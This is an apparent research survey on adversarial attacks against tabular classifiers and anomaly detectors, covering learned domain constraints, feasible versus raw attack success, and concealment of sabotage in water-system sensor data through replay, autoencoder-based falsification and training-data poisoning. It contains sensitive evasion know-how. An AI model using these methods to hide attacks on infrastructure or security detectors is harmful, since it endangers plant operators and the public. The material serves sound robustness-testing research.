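The soundness figures rest on four rules, two of which look more like patterns in the dataset than limits on which customers can exist. One is that students are single and no older than 35, which 0.2% of the genuine records break. The other is that administrative staff have a secondary education. A bank could easily have a married student or an administrator with a degree among its customers. The figures are good enough to show that Valiant's constraints miss most violations, but they could change considerably if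 measured against other rules.

The simulation also required the four hand-written rules to choose the best set, and an attacker without a rulebook wouldn't have them. Such an attacker could estimate completeness by setting aside some genuine records, but would have no impossible records for estimating soundness. They could copy the published setting of 5,000 rules, though it might not suit their data. Ben-Tov and colleagues did this for Adult, which had no hand-written rules.

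Some attacks don't use explicit rules. Dyrmishi and colleagues count 13 such studies, most of which use generative models trained to produce records resembling the sample. They cite a test in which up to 99% of the records from such models broke known constraints. Producing records that resemble real data on average is evidently much easier than producing records that obey an exact rule.

### Do constraints make a model more robust?

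In one sense, constraints must make an attack harder, because they can only take options away from the attacker. The disagreement is about how much harder they make it.

Ben-Tov and colleagues repeated the 2021 test on phishing pages with constraints from Valiant's algorithm at k = 1. The table gives feasible success rates after projection:

| Attack | Feasible success |
|---|---|
| PGD, as Sheatsley and colleagues reported it | 60.0% |
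| CSP, as Sheatsley and colleagues reported it | 60.0% |
| PGD, tuned by Ben-Tov and colleagues | 67.1% |
| CaFA | 87.6% |

They concluded that the earlier attacks had been too weak and that such constraints offer much less protection than the 2021 paper suggested. They attributed most of the improvement to using steps suited to each field and repairing as few fields as possible.

The comparison isn't exact because Ben-Tov and colleagues could not obtain the 2021 code, trained a larger network and sorted the numbers into ranges by a different method. When they rebuilt the earlier PGD attack, it reached only 32.4%. However, CaFA also reached 87.8% on the bank data and 83.2% on Adult under constraints from Valiant's algorithm, so its success was not limited to the phishing data.

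This is a fair rebuttal of the claim that these constraints stop attacks. It is weaker evidence about whether real constraints do, because Valiant's are so loose. They also suit CaFA particularly well, because the researchers sorted each continuous field in the phishing data into only six bins, and CaFA moves a numerical field by at most a thirtieth of its total range. Many of its changes will stay within one bin, where no clause can detect them.

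The same attack did much worse under the stricter denial constraints:

| Dataset | CaFA under Valiant's constraints | CaFA under denial constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 87.6% | 58.5% |
| Bank | 87.8% | 27.3% |
| Adult | 83.2% | 32.4% |

Ben-Tov and colleagues also varied the number of denial constraints on the bank data while keeping the model and the attack the same. As the quality of the constraint set rose from 13% to about 80% on their combined measure, feasible success fell from about 78% to about 30%. Depending on which success rate they saw, readers could conclude that the same model was very vulnerable or fairly safe.

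The results therefore support a weaker form of the claim that constraints add robustness. Good constraints do seem to make attacks harder, by a lot on two of the three datasets, but part of the drop in attack success is an artefact. The denial constraints reject about 12% of genuine records in the bank data and 15% in Adult, so they probably also reject some altered records that could exist. The true attack success rate for the bank's model could therefore be above 27.3%. It could also be lower, because the constraints accepted a quarter of the impossible test records. We can't tell which without a list of the real constraints.

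A tester should therefore report the completeness and soundness of a learned constraint set next to any success rate that depends on it. A drop in the success rate after switching to a new set shows that the model is safer only if the new set is closer to the true constraints.

### What data the attacker needs

The attacker needs genuine records with the same columns and coding as the target's, or enough information to convert records to that format. The attacker can learn the constraints without labels. Sheatsley and colleagues used labels separately, to keep each altered record within the range of values seen for its class, so that a disguised attack would still behave like an attack.

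Both teams gave the attacker a lot of data. Sheatsley and colleagues learned the constraints from the full datasets, including the records they later attacked. Ben-Tov and colleagues mined theirs from the model's training data, which was about 39,000 records for the bank dataset. The survey by Grosse and colleagues suggests that few outsiders have data like this. A more realistic test would mine the constraints from a separate, much smaller sample.

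Small samples leave false rules in place. If the attacker in the protocol example never records DNS over UDP, the attacker keeps the clause "the protocol is TCP, or the service is NTP" and believes that UDP carries only NTP.

*Overcoming Over-Fitting in Constraint Acquisition via Query-Driven Interactive Refinement* (Balafas, Tsouros and colleagues, 2025) shows the same thing with Sudoku. Given a few completed grids, a program correctly learned that numbers cannot repeat in a row, column or block. It also learned that they cannot repeat along a diagonal, because they happened not to in those grids. The paper's method corrects such errors by asking questions about doubtful rules. Similarly, if a service rejects malformed records, an attacker could submit a record that breaks a suspected rule and see whether the service accepts it. An attacker without such access would have no way to find out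 that the rule is false.

Constraints learned from a large sample still include some false rules. When Sheatsley and colleagues learned constraints from the roughly 126,000 NSL-KDD training records alone, those constraints rejected 401 genuine records in the test set, or 1.7%. For phishing pages, the learned constraints rejected 14 genuine records, or 0.45%. At these rates, false rules would rarely hamper an attacker with this much data.

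Constraints that allow exceptions can be learned more reliably from small samples. Livshits and colleagues found that a fairly small sample of a table yielded most of the approximate rules that the whole table did, while cutting the running time by up to 90%. But they compared the rules with those from the full table, which may not be the true ones. An attacker who allows exceptions may also exclude a rare but genuine type of record because it breaks a rule, even though a model that has seen few such records may be easier to fool with one.

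Old samples can mislead. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a new employee receives an ID that is already in use, so a system that still requires unique IDs will flag a valid record. Similarly, if a lender starts to offer 84-month loans, an attacker with last year's records will wrongly treat them as impossible. New records solve this problem because any rule they break can be deleted. Zhou and colleagues' program updates denial constraints this way without starting from scratch, and it adds conditions to the broken rules so that they hold again.

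Learning that something has become impossible is harder. If a service stops supporting UDP, the attacker's old records still show it running over UDP. Those records led the attacker to delete the clause ruling out UDP, which would now be true, and collecting new records doesn't restore it. Sheatsley and colleagues suggest logging which clauses each record led the attacker to delete, so that the attacker can restore them when those records expire. Without such a log, the attacker has to discard the old records and relearn all the constraints from less data.

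A tester with several years of records can simulate this by mining the attacker's constraints from the oldest year and checking the altered records against today's rules.

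## A case without access to the model: sensor data in water systems

An attacker can learn a system's constraints without writing them down as rules. Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, tested such an attacker on two water distribution systems. The attacker sabotages the plant and falsifies sensor readings to hide the sabotage from a detector. The researchers varied the attacker's knowledge of the data and of the detector separately.

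In these systems, small industrial computers called programmable logic controllers (PLCs) read the sensors and switch the pumps and valves. They send the readings to a central supervisory system, which passes them to the detector. The attacker changes the readings on their way to the supervisory system.

### Readings that have to fit the plant

Suppose a tank with straight sides has a floor area of 100 square metres. If 50 cubic metres of water flow in each hour and 30 flow out, the level has to rise by 0.2 metres an hour. Readings that showed these flows and a constant level would be impossible together, even though each looks ordinary by itself. This is a relation constraint like the loan instalment, except that it also links readings taken at different times. Other constraints link sensors at a single moment, such as the constraint that a pump that is off has a speed of zero.

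Nobody wrote these rules into the detector. It is an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce its input, and its training data contain only normal operation. It receives the latest readings from all n sensors, along with some earlier ones, and outputs a reconstruction of the latest. The detector then calculates the reconstruction error:

error = (1/n) × the sum over all sensors of (reading − reconstruction)²

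The network reproduces familiar combinations of readings well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large error suggests that something is wrong. The alarm threshold is the 99.5th percentile of the errors on the training readings. To limit false alarms, the detector averages the error over a short period before comparing it with the threshold.

A lender's system may reject an impossible loan before it reaches the model. In the water system, the autoencoder itself checks the readings, so false ones have to match what it has learned about the plant, which may differ from what physics allows.

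### Knowledge of the data and knowledge of the detector

Erba and colleagues split Biggio and Roli's list of what an attacker knows into two parts. The *data tuple* (D, X) covers the recorded readings and the sensors. The *defence tuple* (f, w) covers the detector's algorithm and parameters.

The black-box attacker knows only that the plant uses a detector of this general type, and doesn't know f or w. They also can't query the detector, because a failed attempt might raise the alarm. Instead, they record readings during normal operation and train their own autoencoder on them, as a model of the plant rather than a surrogate for the detector. During the sabotage, they pass the true readings through this network, which pulls abnormal values towards combinations typical of normal operation, and they send on the result.

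The white-box attacker can run readings through the detector and see how much each sensor adds to the error. They take the sensor that adds the most, try other values from its normal range, and keep the value that gives the lowest error. They repeat this until the error falls below the threshold or the search reaches its limit. This attacker doesn't need recordings to learn how the sensors relate, because the detector's errors reveal some of the constraints between them.

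The black-box attack also uses two rules that the researchers supplied instead of deriving them from the recordings. A neural network outputs values such as 0.93 for a pump that can only be on (1) or off (0), so the first rule rounds these values. The second sets the speed of a stopped pump to zero. An attacker could probably work out both rules from the recordings.

### Detection with and without concealment

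BATADAL is a simulated water network from a competition for attack detectors, with 43 sensor and status readings and a year of data from normal operation. WADI is a real test installation in Singapore, with two weeks of normal readings from 82 sensors. The table gives the detector's *recall*, the share of time steps under attack that it flags, so lower recall means the attack is better concealed.

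| Concealment | BATADAL | WADI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Black-box, all the normal data | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| Black-box, 5% of the normal data | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| White-box | 0.14 | 0.07 |

Knowing the detector gave the attacker no advantage on BATADAL. It helped a lot on WADI, but the black-box attack still removed more than half of the detections there. The white-box search has a limited number of attempts, so a more thorough search might do better on BATADAL.

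The black-box attack also worked on two other types of neural network trained on BATADAL, cutting recall from 0.63 to 0.12 on one and from 0.67 to 0.18 on the other. The attacker did not have to adapt anything, presumably because all three detectors had learned the behaviour of the same plant.

Erba and colleagues also ran the detector live at the WADI installation and repeated five of the dataset's manipulations. The detector caught four of them without concealment, but none when either attack was used to conceal them.

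### Why less data did not hurt on WADI

To simulate an attacker with fewer recordings, the researchers drew random samples of the normal data, ten for each sample size. On BATADAL, recall stayed at about 0.15 until the attacker had only a quarter of the data, then rose to 0.25 with a tenth and was 0.22 with a twentieth. At the two smallest sizes, the results varied much more from sample to sample.

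On WADI, recall fell from 0.31 with all the data to 0.24 with a quarter or a tenth of it. With a twentieth, Erba and colleagues report 0.24 in their main text but 0.50 in an appendix. The lower figure fits better with their other results and with their statement that the attack improved as the data shrank. If 0.50 is correct, the attack needs more than a twentieth of the data, though a tenth is still enough.

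Their explanation is that WADI is a small plant with repetitive stages, so 16 hours of readings may capture its behaviour, and that the attacker's network generalised better from less data. The sampling rate probably matters too. WADI records every second, so a twentieth of two weeks is still about 60,000 time steps. *Blind Concealment from Reconstruction-based Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Walita, Erba and colleagues, 2023) reports 48,107 time steps in the BATADAL training set, and a twentieth of that is only about 2,400.

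A random sample is also much more informative than a continuous recording with the same number of readings. A random twentieth of the WADI data contains one reading every 20 seconds, on average, across the whole two weeks. An intruder who listens for 16 hours in a row might miss a weekend or a rarely used pump. A test with a realistic intruder should use one continuous recording, preferably from a different period than the detector's training data.

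### When the attacker controls only some sensors

The simplest way to hide sabotage is to replay old readings. This requires no knowledge of the plant or the detector, and *Attack Detection using Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) cites the Stuxnet malware as a real example. When Erba and colleagues replayed old readings for every sensor, recall fell to 0 on BATADAL and 0.07 on WADI, at least as low as with either of their own attacks. Old readings from normal operation satisfy every relation between sensors because they occurred together.

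Replay runs into trouble when the attacker controls only some of the sensors. If yesterday's tank level appears next to today's flow, the two may contradict each other. A learned model can instead choose a level that fits the flow the attacker cannot change. The table shows recall when the attacker controls favourable sets of sensors:

| Sensors controlled | Replay | Black-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
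| BATADAL, 25 of 43 | 0.94 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| BATADAL, 4 of 43 | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| WADI, 30 of 82 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.07 |
| WADI, 4 of 82 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.12 |

When the attacker replayed 25 sensors on BATADAL, the detector flagged 94% of the attack, compared with 60% when the attacker hid nothing. Erba and colleagues conclude that replay backfires unless the attacker controls at least 95% of the sensors. That conclusion does not hold for WADI, where replaying 4 sensors lowered recall from 0.68 to 0.44, and replaying 70 lowered it to 0.55.

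The gap can also be smaller for an intruder who takes over a single PLC and gets whatever sensors are connected to it. In that case, recall on BATADAL was 0.36 with replay and 0.34 with the black-box attack, compared with 0.64 and 0.36 on WADI.

### Reading, writing and knowing

An attacker who controls a PLC can read data and disrupt signals, and a threat model should list these two abilities separately from knowledge. *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries* (Teixeira, Shames and colleagues, 2012) describes attackers of control systems by what they know about the system beforehand, which data they can read and which signals they can disrupt. A replay attacker needs both abilities but doesn't need to know anything about the system.

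Erba and colleagues' results show how reading and writing affect the black-box attack:

| Sensors the attacker can read | Sensors the attacker can change | Recall, BATADAL | Recall, WADI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | All | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| All | Those on one PLC | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Those on one PLC | Those on one PLC | 0.39 | 0.45 |

In these tests, the attacker knows nothing about the detector's internals. Restricting what the attacker can change weakens the attack most on BATADAL, while restricting what they can read matters more on WADI. An attacker who sees only one PLC can learn how that PLC's sensors relate to each other but not how they relate to the rest of the plant, so limiting what the attacker can read also limits their knowledge of the constraints.

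### Fooling the detector without obeying physics

Low recall shows that the detector accepted the false readings, but those readings may still be physically impossible. Erba and colleagues did not measure feasibility separately. The black-box attack outperformed replay, which is indirect evidence that it had learned some real relations.

In Erba and Tippenhauer (2020), in *No Need to Know Physics*, the attacker doesn't try to respect the plant's physics at all. The simplest attack replaces each sensor's readings with its average, as if the whole plant had stopped. The researchers tried it on four detectors of other types:

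| What the detector checks | Recall, no concealment | Recall, constant values | Recall, full replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor's pattern over time | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Rules learned from all the sensors | 0.47 | Below 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Prediction of one sensor from its past | 0.28 | 0 | Below 0.01 |
| Three sensors at two moments | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The rule-based detector failed because most of its rules apply only when something changes. The last detector resisted constant values because it checks relations both between sensors and over time. When the researchers removed either kind of check, constant values fooled it completely. An attacker therefore needs to know only the constraints the detector has learned, which for some detectors are very few.

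Walita and colleagues describe an attacker who poisons the autoencoder's training data with records that show the pumps and valves in a combination that never normally occurs. The detector learns to treat this combination as normal whatever the sensors show, so the attacker can later hide an attack by reporting it. The detector's average recall fell to 0.19. The attacker doesn't need to understand the process but must be able to change the training data.

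Newer detectors build physical constraints directly into the model. In *Graph Attention Networks with Physical Constraints for Anomaly Detection*, Homaei, Khazrak and colleagues (2026) raised the F1 score, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct, from 0.946 to 0.979 on BATADAL. But most of the original BATADAL attacks hide themselves by replaying or shifting readings (*PIA*, 2026), so a high score on them is weak evidence that a detector would catch an attacker who has learned how the sensors relate.

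### When observation can replace written rules

Erba and colleagues' attacker never sees the equations of the water network, yet can often produce readings that the detector accepts. Observing a system can therefore replace much of the explicit knowledge of its constraints. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (ud din and Ahmed, 2026) supports this for vehicles. The attacker records normal traffic on a car's internal network, learns to predict the car's position in the lane and falsifies that one signal. In simulation, the car drifted 1.25 metres off course, and no detector raised the alarm more than 2.4% of the time.

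An attacker with full knowledge of the vehicle and its detector did about as well as one with only recordings. Under the car industry's risk standard, the attack's feasibility rating rose from "Low" to "High" because it required only recordings. A threat model that assumed the attacker needed the equations would have badly underestimated this risk.

The result depends on three assumptions that ud din and Ahmed state: the attacker can read and overwrite the traffic, has a long and clean recording, and attacks under operating conditions like those recorded. Normal operation may not vary enough to learn from, so in *Iterative Behavioral Identification for Covert Misappropriation Attacks* (2026), the attacker injects signals into the plant to learn more about how it responds, and masks their effects. This requires write access before the main attack starts.

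The attacker also has to decode the traffic. Erba and colleagues start from a table with one column per sensor, but a real intruder captures packets. *Recovering Process Variables from Industrial Network Traffic via Search-Based Optimization* (Sheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard it can be to turn packets into such a table. A 129-byte message can be split into fields in about 10^38 ways, and the layout differs between plants, so an attacker can have every packet and still not know the data format. The paper's program recovers the layout by comparing traffic with the plant's own archive of readings, which an intruder may not have, and it does not handle encrypted messages.

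It is unclear how often real attackers do any of this. Mattos, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Design and Detection of Covert Man-in-the-Middle Cyberattacks on Water Treatment Plants*, reviewed 30 incidents at water facilities and found that reports rarely mention attackers learning a model of the plant. They think it more likely that investigators miss this preparation than that it doesn't happen. But attackers at a Norwegian dam in 2025 tried to enter a value of 999%, which suggests they had learned very little about normal operation.

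An attacker with no traffic to observe can't use it in place of explicit rules. They could try to simulate the plant, but Walita and colleagues note that the necessary information is hard to get and that building an accurate simulator is still an open research problem. The remaining option is an attack that preserves the constraints automatically. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi, 2026) describes an attack that shifts only the timing of the attacker's own packets, so that a network detector groups them differently. The attacker needs no queries or recordings of normal traffic, and the packets stay valid because their contents don't change. However, the attack works only on connections with enough packets, and the attacker has to guess the length of the detector's time windows.

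A learned approximation would be less useful against a lender, even if the attacker could observe plenty of data. The autoencoder tolerates small errors, so a slightly wrong tank level may pass, but a lender that checks the instalment to the cent would reject 222.50 when the formula gives 222.44.

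## Measuring and reporting what constraint knowledge changes

A tester can measure how much constraint knowledge helps an attacker by running the same attack with and without the constraints. The knowledge can appear to help or hurt, depending on which successes the tester counts.

### Raw and feasible success

The *raw success rate* counts every altered input that fools the model. The *feasible success rate* counts only those that could also exist:

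raw success rate = altered inputs that fool the model / inputs attacked

feasible success rate = altered inputs that fool the model and satisfy the constraints / inputs attacked

In an invented example, a tester attacks 1,000 loan applications that a model correctly rejects. An uninformed attack, which ignores the constraints, gets 700 of them approved, but only 50 of those 700 records are feasible. An informed attack gets 400 approved, all feasible.

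| Hypothetical result | Uninformed attack | Informed attack |
|---|---|---|
| Raw success rate | 70% | 40% |
| Feasible success rate | 5% | 40% |
| Share of successes that are feasible | 7% | 100% |

Constraint knowledge makes the attacker eight times as effective by feasible success, raising the rate from 5% to 40%. It also lowers raw success, so a lender who looks only at that measure might worry less about well-informed attackers. A tester who runs only the uninformed attack will miss the 40% result and will report 70% without a feasibility check or 5% with one.

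Real tests show the same reversal. Ben-Tov and colleagues attacked a phishing detector with TabPGD, CaFA's gradient attack. Adding constraints mined from data lowered raw success from 99.8% to 78.5% but raised feasible success from 19.3% to 67.0%.

The last row of the table helps to diagnose an attack but is misleading as a headline result, because an attack that fooled the model only once in 1,000 attempts would score 100% if that one record were feasible.

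Researchers also use different denominators for the success rate. Li counts only records that the target classified correctly before the attack, so every success is caused by the attack. Ben-Tov and colleagues' formula divides by all test inputs and counts every wrong answer. Their bank model was 89.0% accurate, so the formula, taken literally, would give an attack that changed nothing a raw success rate of about 11%. That is large compared with the feasible success rates of around 10% that several attacks had on the same dataset.

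### Changing only the constraint knowledge

For a fair comparison, both attackers need the same inputs, target model, algorithm, limit on the size of the change, and number of steps or queries. The tester also has to judge both with the same feasibility check. Li shows how to match query counts, though that study compared three algorithms rather than two levels of knowledge. On NSL-KDD, the algorithms made 420, 400 and 410 queries per record to the surrogate model.

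Constraint knowledge can leak into the uninformed attack through its settings. Ben-Tov and colleagues chose each attack's settings to maximise feasible success, which a tester can measure only with the constraints. An attacker who didn't know the constraints would have to guess some settings, such as how far to move each field. To avoid this leak, a tester could tune the uninformed attack on raw success alone.

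An attacker who knows the constraints can do at least as well as one who doesn't, because they can run the uninformed attack and discard the infeasible results. If the informed attack scores lower, it uses the constraints badly or the two runs differ in some other way. On the bank data, standard PGD's feasible success rate fell from 54.3% without the constraints to 26.9% with them. The solver that applied the constraints also enforced valid formats and limited the size of the change, which may explain the drop.

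A tester can correct for this by crediting the informed attacker with every input on which either attack had a feasible success. Suppose 20 of the uninformed attack's 50 feasible successes in the loan example came from applications on which the informed attack failed. The informed attacker's rate is then at least 42%, rather than 40%.

### CaFA with the constraints switched off

Ben-Tov and colleagues ran each of their attacks with and without access to the mined relations, partly to estimate how well an attacker would do with no data to mine. These are the feasible success rates on the phishing data, with constraints from Valiant's algorithm:

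| Attack | Without the constraints | With the constraints |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, tuned | 3.3% | 67.1% |
| TabPGD | 54.7% | 82.5% |
| CaFA (TabPGD, changing as few fields as possible) | 77.7% | 87.6% |

PGD depended almost entirely on the constraints, while CaFA lost only about 10 points without them. CaFA still used the format constraints when the relations were switched off, whereas PGD treated every field as an ordinary number. CaFA also adjusts its steps to each field's range, so the gap between PGD and TabPGD in the middle column isn't due to format constraints alone.

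Changing fewer fields helps because the original record already satisfies every relation, so a relation can break only if the attack alters at least one of its fields. An attack that alters five of the phishing data's 10 fields at random leaves any given pair untouched 22% of the time, compared with 62% for an attack that alters only two. Real attacks don't choose fields at random, but tests of TabPGD under the stricter denial constraints showed the same trend. Its feasible successes altered 5.5 fields on average without access to the relations, and 19% of all its records were feasible. When it minimised the number of altered fields, the average fell to 2.1 and the feasible share rose to 50%.

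This works best when relations leave some slack. If a borrower has three open credit accounts and nine in total, the attack can change either number a little without breaking the rule that open accounts cannot exceed the total. An equation such as the instalment formula leaves no slack, so changing only one of its fields always breaks it. This may be why attacks that ignored the constraints produced no feasible records on the loan and botnet data of Simonetto and colleagues, where the constraints include exact formulas.

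The gain from constraint knowledge also depends on how strict the check is. Under the denial constraints, the relations made a bigger difference to CaFA:

| Dataset | CaFA, without | CaFA, with | MoEvA2, without | MoEvA2, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 47.4% | 58.5% | 38.7% | 43.5% |
| Bank | 16.0% | 27.3% | 8.4% | 8.8% |
| Adult | 20.4% | 32.4% | 18.4% | 20.5% |

On the bank data, the relations raised CaFA's success by 70%, compared with 13% on the phishing data under Valiant's looser rules.

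The attacker in the CaFA and PGD runs always had white-box access, so those results show what constraint knowledge adds for someone who can already calculate the best direction in which to change a record. MoEvA2, the genetic search, comes closer to a black-box attack because it uses only the model's probabilities. It gained at most five points from the relations, and its gain on the bank data amounts to about four records in 1,000. But MoEvA2 could query the model as often as it needed and always got an answer, even for impossible records.

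### Eleven real phishing pages

All these rates depend on mined constraints, so Ben-Tov and colleagues also tried to build pages that matched some of the altered records. They took 11 recent phishing pages from PhishTank, a public archive, all of which their detector had caught. For each page, they extracted the features, ran an attack on them and tried to edit the page's address and HTML by hand to match the altered record. They then noted whether this was possible.

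One recipe called for an address with one more character and one fewer digit, and for a page that used the "mailto" function, which opens an email. The researchers put the function in a part of the page's code that never runs. The edited page looked and worked as before, and the detector missed it.

The best versions of the attack evaded the detector with six of the 11 pages, or about 55%. Adding the mined constraints gave no improvement over changing only a few fields. The constraints included coarse rules, such as that an address cannot contain more digits than characters, but missed finer ones about how the percentages of different kinds of links are related. A record could therefore satisfy every mined rule and still describe an impossible page.

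Six successes on only 11 pages give a 95% confidence interval of about 23% to 83%, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the constraints. The researchers also judged for themselves which recipes were possible. The study is still valuable because its feasibility judgments do not rely on mined constraints. It suggests that poor constraint knowledge may add nothing to a careful attack, though an attacker who knew the real link rules might have done better.

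### Black-box tests on network traffic

One black-box comparison comes from AURORA, a testing tool that Silva and colleagues developed. They used it on a CatBoost model, which is built from decision trees, that classifies network traffic by four fields: the protocol, the state of the connection, the bytes sent and the longest gap between packets. The first section described their attempts to cause any wrong answer. They also tried to disguise 737 records of malicious traffic as benign, using the image attacks both in their original form and with valid formats restored afterwards:

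| Attack | Original form | Format restored afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 100% | 12.2% |
| HopSkipJump | 100% | 48.3% |
| A2PM, designed for tables | – | 84.5% |

The first two attacks need only the model's labels. Here too, the attack designed for tables shows that requiring valid formats protects the model much less than the restored image attacks suggest.

For the two image attacks, the last column is a weak estimate of what an informed attacker could do, because AURORA rounds the numbers and picks one category per field only after the search ends. This moved some records back out of the benign class. Silva and colleagues suggest enforcing validity at every step in future versions. AURORA also doesn't check relations between fields, so "valid" here means valid only in format.

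AURORA also reports *distance-adjusted* rates, which readers could mistake for feasible success rates. It multiplies the whole success rate by a factor that shrinks as the typical change to a record grows. When HopSkipJump tried to cause any wrong answer, this factor was about 0.0014, which lowered its rate from 81.8% to 0.12%. Counting only the feasible successes could have given a rate above or below 0.12%.

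The tool combines such rates into a robustness score from 0 to 100. In the worst case, the model scored 73 ("robust") against the original image attacks but 13 ("not robust") against a second set, which combined the image attacks with restored formats and A2PM. Silva and colleagues use the difference to warn that unsuitable attacks can make a model look safe. Most of the difference comes from A2PM, which was only in the second set. By their formula, the model would score about 56 against the restored image attacks alone.

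*Constraining Adversarial Attacks on Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Alhussien, Aleroud and colleagues, 2024) compares black-box and white-box attacks on two network traffic datasets, UNSW-NB15 and IoT-23. Its constraints cover which fields can change, what values each can take, how fields depend on each other and how the altered records are distributed. The black-box attacker estimates some of these dependencies from records collected while querying the model.

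The constraints made white-box attacks such as Carlini & Wagner and DeepFool much less successful. On UNSW-NB15, Carlini & Wagner's success rate fell from 99.3% to 42.2%, and DeepFool's fell from nearly 100% to nearly zero. On IoT-23, DeepFool's success rate fell from 95.2% to 34.4%. The constraints hardly affected ZOO, the black-box attack.

This comparison does not show that constraints matter less to black-box attackers, because ZOO attacked a decision tree while the other two attacks targeted a neural network. Even without constraints, ZOO succeeded on at most about 20% of the UNSW-NB15 records. ZOO changes a field slightly and measures how the model's score changes, but a decision tree's score stays the same until a field crosses a threshold, so most small changes give ZOO no information. In the AURORA test, also on a tree-based model, ZOO failed on every record and typically left it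 unchanged. An attack that changes little will break few constraints, and 75.3% of ZOO's records were already valid before Alhussien and colleagues applied any constraints. When they ran ZOO against a neural network, the constraints reduced its success more than they had against the decision tree, but less than they reduced the success of the white-box attacks.

They report the shares of valid and successful records separately, which leaves the feasible success rate unknown. For Carlini & Wagner with constraints, 75.9% of records were valid and 42.2% succeeded. If both figures describe the same records, between 18% and 42% were both valid and successful.

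Alhussien and colleagues also tested whether adversarial examples transferred to other models. Without constraints, DeepFool's examples fooled a similar neural network 99.8% of the time. With constraints, few of them did, but few had fooled the original network either. Carlini & Wagner's examples transferred to the similar network about equally well with and without constraints. ZOO's success fell from 19.5% on the decision tree to under 2% on a model built from many such trees. They conclude that transfer depends on how similar the two models are, with or without constraints.

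Grini, Taheri and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks*, ran seven attacks on a neural network trained on NSL-KDD and found that up to 80.3% of the altered records were invalid. They then filtered out the invalid ones and tried the rest on other models. The table shows what they call severity, their measure of how much an attack harms the target model, for two of the attacks. PGD changes nearly every field and JSMA only a few:

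| Target model | PGD, before filter | PGD, after filter | JSMA, before filter | JSMA, after filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 53.8 | 1.7 | 36.3 | 25.6 |
| Random forest | 48.0 | 4.3 | 41.6 | 4.3 |
| Nearest neighbours | 38.4 | 0.9 | 35.4 | 44.1 |
| Convolutional network | 54.4 | 0.2 | 23.8 | 10.0 |

Except with the random forest, JSMA examples usually survived the filter much better than PGD examples. This fits the CaFA result that changing few fields makes up for some missing knowledge.

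One figure in the table rose after filtering, from 35.4 to 44.1. A filter that only removes records cannot raise the share of the original inputs on which an attack succeeds. So either the severity after filtering is calculated over a different total, such as the records that remained, or the filter's rounding changed some answers. In both cases, the 44.1 is not a feasible success rate.

Grini and colleagues conclude that domain constraints make models considerably more robust. Their test doesn't establish this, because it filters the output of an attack that doesn't know the constraints, and so measures only how often that attack happens to produce valid records. An attacker who knew the constraints would search among valid records from the start.

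None of these three studies runs the same black-box algorithm with and without constraint knowledge throughout its search. Of the tests described here, the MoEvA2 runs come closest, but they use mined constraints and an attacker who sees probabilities. There is still little measurement of how much constraint knowledge helps an attacker who sees only labels.

### What rejected queries cost

These tests also gave uninformed attackers an answer to every query, which a real system might not do. HopSkipJump could submit connection-state values in the hundreds of thousands to the CatBoost model and still get a label. A lender's system might reject a similarly invalid record without scoring it, and the attacker would have used a query without learning which side of the decision boundary the record is on.

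If a system allows Q queries and rejects a share r of them as malformed, the attacker gets Q × (1 − r) answers. An attacker with 1,000 queries, 90% of them infeasible, gets 100 answers. At the same rate, an attacker limited to 100 queries gets only 10 answers, too few for most attacks that rely on labels.

Rejections may also have consequences beyond the wasted query. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, studied a similar cost for image filters. When a filter flags an upload as forbidden, the site may suspend the account, so a flagged query costs the attacker far more than an ordinary one:

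cost = total queries × basic cost + flagged queries × extra cost of being flagged

On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, HopSkipJump needed a median of 1,752 queries to get within a set distance of the original image, and 953 of those queries received the label it was trying to avoid. Such queries could end an attack quickly. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) calculates that if the social network X banned accounts after ten violations, an attacker with about half their posts flagged would last about 20 posts.

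Both studies concern images, which are almost always well formed, but malformed records could count against an attacker in a similar way. A service might suspend a client who keeps sending records that fail its checks. If it suspended clients after ten rejections, it would stop an attacker whose queries were 90% infeasible after about 11 queries. A tester can add a third term, for rejected queries, to the formula.

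An attacker who knows the constraints can avoid most of these wasted queries by checking each record on their own computer and never sending a malformed one. With images, an attacker usually can't tell in advance whether a filter will flag a picture. The label-only attack by Kazoom and colleagues repairs each edit before querying the model, so it should waste few queries on malformed records.

Some systems correct a malformed record instead of rejecting it. If the lender's software recalculates the instalment, its answer applies to the corrected record, and an attacker who doesn't realise this will wrongly attribute the answer to the record they sent.

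If the real system rejects malformed input, a test that queries the model directly understates the value of constraint knowledge. The tester can instead place the system's own checks in front of the model and give attackers with and without constraint knowledge the same query limit. Debenedetti and colleagues recommend reporting total and flagged queries separately so that readers can decide how much weight to give each, and rejected queries should be reported separately for the same reason. Measuring the raw success rate still requires direct access to the model, because a system that rejects impossible records does not reveal whether the model would have misclassified them.

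### How a test goes wrong

The simplest mistake is to leave out the feasibility check. For example, the benchmark by He and colleagues scores attacks on their success and how noticeable their changes are, but not on feasibility. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) points out that limits on the size of a change have a visual meaning for images, but that researchers rarely examine whether such limits make sense for structured security data.

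Testers who can't check feasibility can at least say so when they report their results. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* describes its results on altered network records as "model-space vulnerability" and doesn't claim that every altered record is traffic an attacker could send. It separates these results from those of a second attack, which uses only genuine, unmodified records and so doesn't raise the question of feasibility.

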